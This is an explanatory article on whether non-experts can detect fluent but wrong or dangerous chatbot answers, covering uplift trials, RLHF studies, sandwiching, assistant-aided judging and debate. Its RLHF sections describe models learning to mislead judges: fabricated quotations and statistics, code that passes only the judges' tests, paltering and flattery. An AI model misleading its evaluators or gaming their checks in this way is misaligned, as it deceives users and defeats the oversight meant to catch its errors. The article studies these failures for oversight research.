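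MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged Anthropic to work with third parties to develop new tests for the second threshold, expand its human-run tests and conduct independent risk assessments.

Anthropic used more than 12 experts to assess an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's safety report. The experts' median rating for how much the model helped was 2 out of 4. They found that it saved meaningful time but did not consistently offer new insights. According to the summary, the model also had trouble telling workable approaches from unworkable ones. Users would have to make that distinction themselves, which favours attackers who are already skilled.

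Most of this published testing concerns biology. Anthropic's Mythos Preview report has about one page on chemical risks and about nine on biological ones. Companies have good reason to keep details of weapons tests private, but this leaves outsiders with little basis for judging how well the chemists did their job.

### Does a useful-looking text help anyone?

Even an expert who reads a text accurately cannot establish what a beginner would achieve with it. The best test of that also comes from biology, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI. Both groups could use the internet, and the AI group could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. In 39 four-hour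 sessions over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by specialists and expert forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the completion rate, but it made no significant difference. Forecasters with specialist knowledge were among those who overestimated the help, so specialists can overrate a model too. However, the forecasters were predicting people's performance and did not grade particular replies.

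Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think that it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show careful handling.

The models often supplied incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the right ones about as often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete reply. In medicine, missing such errors endangers the user, but here it would protect the public from an unskilled attacker. A red-teamer who saw only the quick, specific list of materials could easily have overrated its danger.

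The trial does not show that the models were harmless, because so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a large reduction or with more than a doubling. The AI group also got further on average. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a higher share of people completed the step with AI than without it. In growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

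The result also may not apply to chemistry, where the practical obstacles differ, or to people with more training. Newer models probably make fewer of the errors that held these participants back. A developer could run a similar trial with harmless chemical tasks, but it would be slow. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial ended, so most release decisions will still depend on experts reading what the model writes.

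## Why do fluent errors get past people, and does training make it worse?

Readers who cannot check an answer's content have to judge it by how it is written. Clear prose, a confident tone, a full explanation, technical terms and references all suggest that the writer knows the subject. That inference is reasonable when the writer is a person, because someone who knew nothing about contract law would struggle to write three orderly paragraphs about it with the right terms and a list of statutes. A language model can write those paragraphs even when its answer is wrong, so the same signs are much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

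According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people treat tone, fluency and length as signs of expertise, especially when they are short of time. Psychologists have documented these shortcuts for decades. The evaluators in the 2025 study recognised fewer chatbot errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent.

A small medical study illustrates that clarity is a poor guide to safety. Yigit, Kaynak and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted decision-making in mild traumatic brain injury*, tested GPT-4 on 17 published cases of head injury and had four emergency medicine specialists rate its answers from 1 to 7. In five answers, the specialists found critical errors, meaning ones that could lead to serious harm or death. In one case, a young child gradually lost the use of an arm after a short fall. GPT-4 discussed fractures, dislocations and nerve injuries but did not mention a possible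 stroke.

The specialists rated the answers with critical errors slightly lower than the others for ease of understanding (6.05 against 6.47, not a statistically significant difference) but much lower for scientific adequacy (4.15 against 6.31). These averages come from the paper's table. Its text gives 5.1 and 5.6 for ease of understanding and 4.2 and 6.1 for adequacy, but the pattern is the same. The study had only five faulty answers, so it could have missed a real difference in clarity, and no lay people took part. Still, the specialists marked the faulty answers down mainly for their medical content, which a lay reader could not have assessed.

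### How much do people learn from a model's explanation?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers used three models that are now old, and chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time.

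Given one correct and one incorrect answer with the models' usual explanations, a participant would on average have been more confident in the correct one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers were higher for the correct one 75% to 78% of the time, but people who use a chatbot do not normally see these. The models' explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in those probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

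In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. An opening such as "I am not sure" made people less confident. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's own probability, people's confidence was a better guide to whether an answer was correct. Denecke and Gabarron found that tone had little effect in health replies, but the statements of doubt in this experiment were much blunter.

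Participants seldom had their own knowledge to rely on. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions.

People can do worse than guessing when the wrong answer is the more appealing one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw an AI's answers without explanations or sources agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones. They also spent less time on the wrong ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary questions. It is more relevant to subjects on which the public already holds a mistaken belief, because a chatbot that repeats the belief will sound right.

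Longer answers do not always make errors harder to detect. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals check 15 of GPT-5's answers to reasoning problems, seven of which contained planted errors. The estimated detection rate was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. There were only two or three faulty answers of each length on average, so the medium ones may have contained errors that were easier to spot. The researchers had changed only the conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could have noticed that the two did not fit. The participants still missed many of the errors, although most of them regularly did analytical work.

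References could protect readers, but only if readers open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 83 of the 197 people who saw answers with citations checked at least one. The other 114 could not have known whether the citations were relevant. Those who checked tended to trust the answers less. When people checked citations that the researchers had chosen at random, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations.

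### Irrelevant neuroscience

Technical vocabulary can make an explanation more satisfying even when it adds nothing. Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested this in 2008 with explanations of psychological findings, such as the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when judging other people's knowledge than their own, which restates the finding. Some participants read these explanations with an added remark that brain scans pointed to circuitry in the frontal lobe, which did not help explain the finding.

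Weisberg's team ran the experiment with 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Novices and students rated bad explanations higher when they included irrelevant neuroscience. Experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying when irrelevant neuroscience was added. The student group was small, but its result suggests that some training in a subject may not protect readers from its jargon.

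The effect has held up fairly well. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (2024), Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues tested 430 people, from those without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. The irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Väth and colleagues also cite a combined analysis of 60 experiments, with 13,800 participants, that found a mild effect on laypeople.

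The replication gives less reason to trust experts. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated good explanations 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20. Greater expertise did not significantly widen that gap, and some people with years of academic experience gave 2 or 3 to explanations that explained nothing. Expertise seems to have made the jargon less appealing without clearly making people better at recognising an empty explanation. However, the study had fewer than the 1,000 participants the researchers had hoped for, and a larger sample might have revealed an improvement.

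Väth and colleagues also had data from 887 biology and biochemistry students who, during a lecture, each rated one explanation of the finding about other people's knowledge. The neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to 2, and barely changed the average for the bad one. Results varied widely from year to year, and the pattern became clear only after about 400 students had taken part. With a single example, it is hard to know whether the neuroscience failed to persuade the students because they were unusually alert or because the example was unusually weak.

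Jargon also makes an explanation longer, and Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found that people prefer longer explanations. But Väth and colleagues cite several studies in which length alone could not explain the appeal of neuroscience. Even an empty label can make an explanation more appealing, according to earlier research summarised in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*. For example, a chatbot might tell someone with an itchy rash that the cause is "idiopathic urticaria", which sounds like an explanation but means hives with no known cause.

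### The same danger in different words

People rating how harmful a text is may also respond more to its wording than its content. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of the ratings developers use to train models do not express a settled judgement. People who have no view will still give a score when asked, and others form a judgement on the spot from whatever in the text catches their attention. In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

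Ghafouri and colleagues also examined a dataset in which 100 people had rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. In one of three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, both requests asked how to raise a nuclear reactor's power while defeating its safety systems. One person gave 100 to the version that mentioned ignoring alarms, and 0 to the version that mentioned maximising output and suppressing automatic shutdown. The second version reads like an engineering brief, but someone who understood reactors would probably find it just as alarming.

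That was the most extreme case. Across the equivalent pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points, while about 71% were within 15 points. Inattention may explain some of the large differences, although Ghafouri and colleagues say people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent.

The raters' errors in this dataset apparently did not cancel out, because the less consistent half judged requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. Part of this difference may be arithmetical, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, though Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether it would produce a better model. Still, a developer can't assume that adding more ratings of the same kind will correct the average.

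### How selection for approval hides errors

RLHF can turn the habits of human judges into a property of the model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Correctness (R\*)** is what the developer really wants. Establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training.
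- **Human approval (R-human)** is the verdict of an individual person with limited time.
- **The training reward (R-train)** is an automatic score that imitates human approval, like the score from Anthropic's preference model.

A model can raise its training reward by giving more correct answers or, where people cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones, by making incorrect answers look better. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores highly.

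An invented example shows the effect. A model gives 100 answers, and training keeps only those that human judges approve.

| Type of answer | Before selection | Share approved | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Obviously wrong | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Subtly wrong | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Total | 100 | | 64 |

Suppose the trained model then gives these types of answer in the new proportions. Wrong answers fall from 50% of the total to about 30%. The judges have not changed, but their miss rate rises from 38% (19 of 50) to about 69% (13 of 19) because most of the obvious errors are gone and the subtle ones remain. Wrong answers that the judges approve made up 19% of all answers before selection and make up about 20% afterwards, so someone who relied on the judges would be no safer.

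Real RLHF changes the model gradually instead of discarding answers, and it can also introduce new kinds of error. The example still shows why lay red-teamers may struggle with a model trained this way. If they judge answers as the model's raters did, they will tend to miss the same errors, which are the ones training left in place.

### What happened when Wen and colleagues tested this

Wen and colleagues measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), too long for most people to read in that time. In the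 programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could write their own tests for it.

The researchers tried two rewards when training the model on reading. One imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind, and the other was based on the public's general preferences between chatbots. The miss rates in the table cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

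| Task and training reward | Miss rate before RLHF | Miss rate after RLHF | Rise in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Approval rose in every case, while the share of correct answers barely changed. A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that the model was improving.

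The judges do not seem to have become careless. The readers used their full three minutes before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the model's training, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result.

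Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which gave the mistake away. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. It once supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

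The programming task shows most directly how a model can learn its judges' habits. In a pilot study, the judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the official set. After training, some of its faulty programs passed every test that the judges wrote. One of these programs passed 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. The trained model's code was also harder to follow, so the judges had to rely more on their tests.

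For comparison, the researchers trained models on correctness itself. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than further training in general.

The models had about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), which was small even in 2024. The tight time limits probably raised the miss rates, although people who rate chatbots online often spend less than three minutes on an answer. The judges had relevant skills and access to the evidence, unlike a lay tester reading medical advice.

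### A failed replication

A later check of the code casts serious doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The program that calculated the reward never received the passage. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward could favour only answers that sounded right.

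Chandna and colleagues first repeated the training with the general reward in roughly its original form. As in the original, the reward rose but accuracy did not. They then switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and gave both the model and the reward program the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy improved little, which suggests that access to the full passage accounted for most of the gain.

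Chandna and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in the programming task. The training program had truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs. That limit may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. They did not rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the result.

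Wen's team defended the design in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argued that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and that withholding the passage mimics the situation of real raters who have no time to check it. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, since a crowdworker who rates medical advice may also have nothing to check it against. But the original paper presented its method as standard practice without mentioning these restrictions. Its reading results are better evidence about training with very poorly informed feedback than about RLHF in general.

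The critique does not change the finding that people approved about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers, whatever made those answers persuasive. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how many errors people would have missed in the answers of the corrected model, which still got 28% of the questions wrong. As the invented example shows, accuracy can rise while the remaining errors become harder to catch.

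Nobody appears to have repeated the human study on a newer model, but other research points to related effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of a model's answers that received the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but it also increased vague wording, empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). A lay tester who checked a paltering answer one statement at a time might find nothing wrong. These measurements describe the model's language and do not show how often it misled readers.

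Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can reward misleading answers, and they say this has happened in products that learn from users' reactions. Excessive flattery is a similar kind of failure, though it is fairly easy to notice, unlike a fluent error. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), had made the model so flattering that it was unreliable.

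## Can an AI assistant help non-experts judge expert answers?

A lay tester who cannot check an answer could ask a second chatbot about it. For the man on warfarin, a good chatbot might supply the missing warning about ibuprofen. But the second chatbot could be wrong too, and its mistake could be worded just as fluently as the one in the original answer.

Research on this kind of help is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Many experiments in the field build on a design that Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021).

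### Sandwiching

Cotra's main example was health advice. GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, was trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, so she thought it could probably give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. But by default it imitated a random internet user. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had.

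She proposed to "sandwich" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. Researchers would then look for ways to help the less capable group match the judgements of the more capable one. For example, people who speak English but barely any French would try to train a translation model as well as bilingual people could.

Cotra expected the solution to combine several kinds of help. Other models could explain technical terms or summarise relevant papers. Many people could each take a small part of the problem, or the model could explain its answer in simpler language. Researchers could also train the workers and learn to tell their good judgements from their mistakes.

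Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a procedure with three parties:

- The non-experts understand the task but lack some of the knowledge it requires. They supervise the model, using whatever method the researchers want to test.
- The model has most of the necessary knowledge but does not reliably use it.
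- The experts could supervise the model properly, but they only evaluate the result.

In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get good work out of the model, revising their approach until they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then compare the model's work with what it produces under their supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers change the method and repeat the process. Finally, they judge whether any method of that type is good enough and, if not, how often it fails and how much harm the failures are likely to do.

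The experts stay out of the inner loop because the method is meant to work when no expert is available. If a doctor corrected the non-experts halfway through, nobody would know whether they would have noticed the problem themselves. In the post's comments, Cotra endorsed a reader's demand that the experts and their data be "completely and totally absent from the training process".

One commenter doubted that the problem has a good solution. A business owner who needs a contract may not know the law, and the lawyer may not know what the owner wants. The commenter argued that people have faced this problem for centuries, yet an owner who is also a legal expert still usually gets a better contract. Cotra thought that attempts at sandwiching might lead to new ideas.

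If a company releases a medical chatbot because a crowd of testers is satisfied with it, the company has completed the inner loop but skipped the experts' review.

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version at Anthropic. They used multiple-choice questions, with an answer key in place of the experts. The model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. The non-experts could only chat with it, not retrain it.

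One test used MMLU, a set of questions taken largely from practice exams for school, university and professional students. The other gave people five minutes to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied five participants for each test. They answered 100 questions with the assistant, then a different 100 without it or any other outside help.

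| | Specialised exam questions | Long stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Best method using only the model | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The best method without people had the model reason through each question 20 times and answer from the reasoning that a preference model scored highest. People who chatted with the assistant did about ten points better. On the exam questions, they closed a little over half of the gap between unaided people and experts, although the 90% for experts is only the test creators' estimate of what a committee of specialists would score.

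The participants wrote in their notes that they learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer would not influence them early. They also asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, and reset the conversation each time so that the assistant could not repeat its earlier answers.

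### Confidence rose faster than accuracy

Participants attached one of five confidence levels to each answer: 25%, 42%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Bowman and colleagues compared these levels with the share of answers that were correct:

calibration error = average over the five levels of | share correct − stated confidence |

If people were right on 39% of the answers they gave with 42% confidence, that confidence level would contribute an error of 3 points. A perfectly calibrated person would have an error of zero.

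With the assistant, the calibration error on exam questions doubled from 6 to 12. Mean confidence rose from 54% to 80% while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so people went from slightly underrating themselves, on average, to overrating themselves.

The combined vote was worse calibrated, with an error of 18. The group gave 84 of its 100 exam answers with the maximum confidence of 99%, and 81% of those were right. It was therefore almost certain of about 16 of its 22 wrong answers. If a red-teaming organiser had sent a specialist only the answers that the group doubted, the specialist would have seen about six of the errors. The voting method multiplied the participants' probabilities, which makes agreement look like strong evidence. But the participants had all consulted the same assistant, so one false statement from it could have misled several of them.

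On the long stories, the calibration error fell from 17 to 7. Those participants could ask the assistant for a quotation and search the story for it, while the people answering exam questions had nothing to check the assistant against. This may explain the difference in results.

One exam question asked which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. Using the recommended tactics, the participant asked for background, reset the conversation, and asked whether it was true that laissez-faire leadership had produced the most work. The assistant said it was false and that the group with a democratic leader had been the most productive. After another reset, the participant asked the same question about authoritarian leadership. The assistant called that false too, and the participant chose democratic leadership, although the correct answer was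 authoritarian.

The assistant contradicted itself during the conversation. It first said that autocratic leadership had produced "moderate results" and laissez-faire leadership the least work. In its next reply, it called authoritarian leadership the least effective. Someone reading closely might have noticed the contradiction, but both replies pointed away from the right answer, and the participant had no independent knowledge to check them against.

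### Why the gains may not carry over to red teaming

Participants learned the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which tactics worked. A red-teamer who approves a dangerous reply usually never learns of the mistake. The feedback may not have mattered much, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But it removed the hardest part of Cotra's problem, which is knowing when a method is reliable enough to use.

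Bowman and colleagues also excluded the strongest participant from each test. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% without help, compared with 57% for the other four. On the stories, the scores were 89% and 49%. Both excluded participants beat the model, so neither was a non-expert in the sense the design requires. Leaving them out was reasonable, but it made it harder to see cases where the assistant fails to help, and real crowds include such people.

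The form of the task matters most. In a multiple-choice question, exactly one of four options is right, and the participant can ask the assistant about each one. A red-teamer reads a reply that may contain any number of faults, or none, and a fault may be an omission. The red-teamer can't ask the assistant a true-or-false question about a missing warning without first thinking of the warning.

### When people would have done better to agree

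Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested the same idea with subjects that most people know little about. They gave 192 people in the UK four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed each answer, questioned an OpenAI model about it, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for exactly three of each person's four.

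Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. Participants would have done better by agreeing with it every time.

That comparison suits someone who wants correct answers, but a red-teamer wants to find wrong ones. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer, a detection rate of 37.5%. Combined with the overall accuracy of 71%, this implies that participants also rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers.

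The 72 successes give some support to cross-examination. In 40 of them, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from separate facts, or did both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. Most of the rest were luck or slips, such as entering the opposite of the intended answer. Looking for contradictions will help less with a model that is consistently wrong.

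Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 data and found that conversations were shorter when people answered correctly. On exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and the gap was larger in a second dataset. The researchers suggest that people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise deferred to the model, which would raise accuracy without any skill at judging answers. A simpler explanation is that people probably talk longer about harder questions, but the pattern still weakens the case that careful questioning produced the gains.

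### How far do web search and extra time take people?

For a second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, most with no professional experience in medicine or law, to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested investigating.

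People with the list of suggested questions got 73% right, and people without it got 74%. Specialists thought that only about 40% of the questions were likely to be useful to a non-expert. Ten other people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answer, but two others scored 50% and 58%.

Researching GPT-4's answers made the 106 people more confident in them, including the wrong ones. This happened even among those who could earn an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that confirmation bias was the cause, and that people who found a page supporting one claim in an answer became surer of the answer's conclusion.

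Search helped even less with GPQA, the very difficult science questions on which skilled non-experts scored 34% with access to the web and experts scored 65%. Correcting for guessing in the same way as for the laboratory safety test gives:

(0.34 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.12

The non-experts did about as well as someone who knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest. The equivalent figure is 53% for the experts and 46% for the ten people who researched Recchia and colleagues' two-option questions on their own. How much searching can help evidently depends on the questions.

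Models have since scored higher than both groups. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%. That score covers only the 198 hardest questions, while the human figures come from the full set.

An assistant that good can supply knowledge that a search does not. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models had an accuracy of over 17% on specialist biology tasks, compared with about 5% for novices who had only the internet. But a red-teamer needs the assistant to be right where the tested model is wrong, and models sometimes make the same mistakes, as the chatbots did on India's amended contract law.

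### Which kinds of help increase misplaced trust?

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies into two main groups. Some prompt people to consider the evidence themselves, and others are meant to show how reliable the system is, through explanations or statements of confidence.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared several of these at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Participants judged whether single sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Nine groups each saw a different version of this help, and a tenth worked unaided. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure and was right only 60.5% of the time.

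People who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences the assistant had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. But they did significantly worse than unaided people when the assistant was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. A verdict shown with only a confidence score also misled people, even though the score showed that the assistant was unsure.

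The best version of the assistant showed people only search results and quotations, and hid its verdict. When the verdict was right, this version raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The quotations seem to have helped because people still had to interpret them for themselves.

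The benefit of the quotations did not last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. A developer would therefore need to keep testing whether its assistant helps. The study did not test whether quotations help people notice a missing warning.

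*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance with a newer model and a wider range of questions. The study recruited more than 420 laypeople and showed some of them GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on 122 questions where the model was least confident. This raised accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right, but a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

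Xu and colleagues also tested Cotra's idea of splitting a problem into parts. GPT-5-mini divided each question into smaller ones, and people answered the ones it was unsure about. This helped with reading long texts and finding facts, but not with spotting deception by an AI system. For example, when given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model produced questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

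Another option is to have a model criticize the answer. According to earlier work reviewed in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), model-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, but the critics sometimes invent problems. In red teaming, these invented problems would add to the false alarms.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), a theoretical paper, explains when small checks can add up to a sound judgement. In its example, an organiser checks a model's claim that a conference schedule contains no conflicts. If one of 200 requirements is broken, an organiser who checks 50 at random has a one-in-four chance of finding it. More checks raise that chance but also give a tired person more opportunities to reject a sound schedule. Someone who wrongly fails 1% of sound items would reject about 39%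 of perfect schedules after 50 checks (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

The reasoning depends on knowing how likely each check is to expose a false claim. Nobody can calculate that likelihood for a lay reader of medical advice, because there is no complete list of what a safe answer must contain.

### A sandwiching experiment for red teaming

None of these experiments measured whether an assistant helps lay people detect dangerous replies in ordinary chatbot conversations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production. A developer could test whether an assistant helps by using conversations its crowd has already collected.

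Suppose specialists in medicine, law and chemical safety, with time to consult references, grade 1,000 replies from a current model and find 100 dangerous. The faults, including omissions, should be the model's own, because planted errors may be easier to spot. The specialists then keep their grades secret. The developer randomly assigns testers to five groups, and each reply goes to one tester in each group.

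| Testers | Help |
|---|---|
| Laypeople | None |
| Laypeople | Web search |
| Laypeople | Web search and an assistant that gives its verdict and reasons |
| Laypeople | Web search and an assistant that shows only sources and quotations |
| Other specialists | Web search |

Every tester gets the same amount of time per reply. Testers flag or approve each reply, state their confidence, and identify the fault in any reply they flag. Otherwise, a tester who objected only to a harmless sentence in a dangerous reply could get credit for catching the danger. The developer tests people's knowledge beforehand and doesn't exclude anyone afterwards for doing well. Testers never learn whether they were right.

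In the inner loop, the developer's lay team practises on other replies. It can rewrite the instructions or change the assistant as often as it likes, without consulting a specialist. When the team believes its method works, it runs the experiment and predicts its own miss rate. The specialists reveal their grades only after the team has made this prediction. If the team predicts a miss rate of 10% and the real one is 50%, it has learned that its confidence does not justify releasing a model. The outer loop repeats the exercise with a new method and new replies.

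With 100 dangerous replies, a detection rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test could reveal a large benefit but not a small one. The specialists' grades will contain mistakes, so at least two people should grade each reply independently.

The developer should report detection and false-alarm rates separately, and record the assistant's own verdict on every reply. If the assistant flags 60 of the 100 dangerous replies and lay testers flag the same 60, the testers have not improved detection. The most informative figure would be the number of dangerous replies that the testers catch and the assistant misses.

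## Does hearing two models argue help a non-expert judge?

A lay tester who asks one assistant about a doubtful answer hears only one side. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the tester chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, and it has become one of the main approaches to scalable oversight.

### How debate and consultancy work

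Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran their debates in four steps:

1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and states how likely each answer is.
2. Each debater gets one of the answers to defend. Both write an opening statement without seeing the other's.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, and the debaters respond.
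4. The judge restates the probabilities, then either ends the debate or pays a small penalty for another round.

The scoring rule encourages judges to be honest about their doubts:

judge's score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally assigns to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. Before the penalty, a judge who is certain and right scores 0, one who assigns the correct answer 50% scores −1, and one who assigns it 10% scores about −3.3. Each debater's score depends only on the probability the judge assigns to that debater's answer, so a debater with the wrong answer still scores higher by being convincing.

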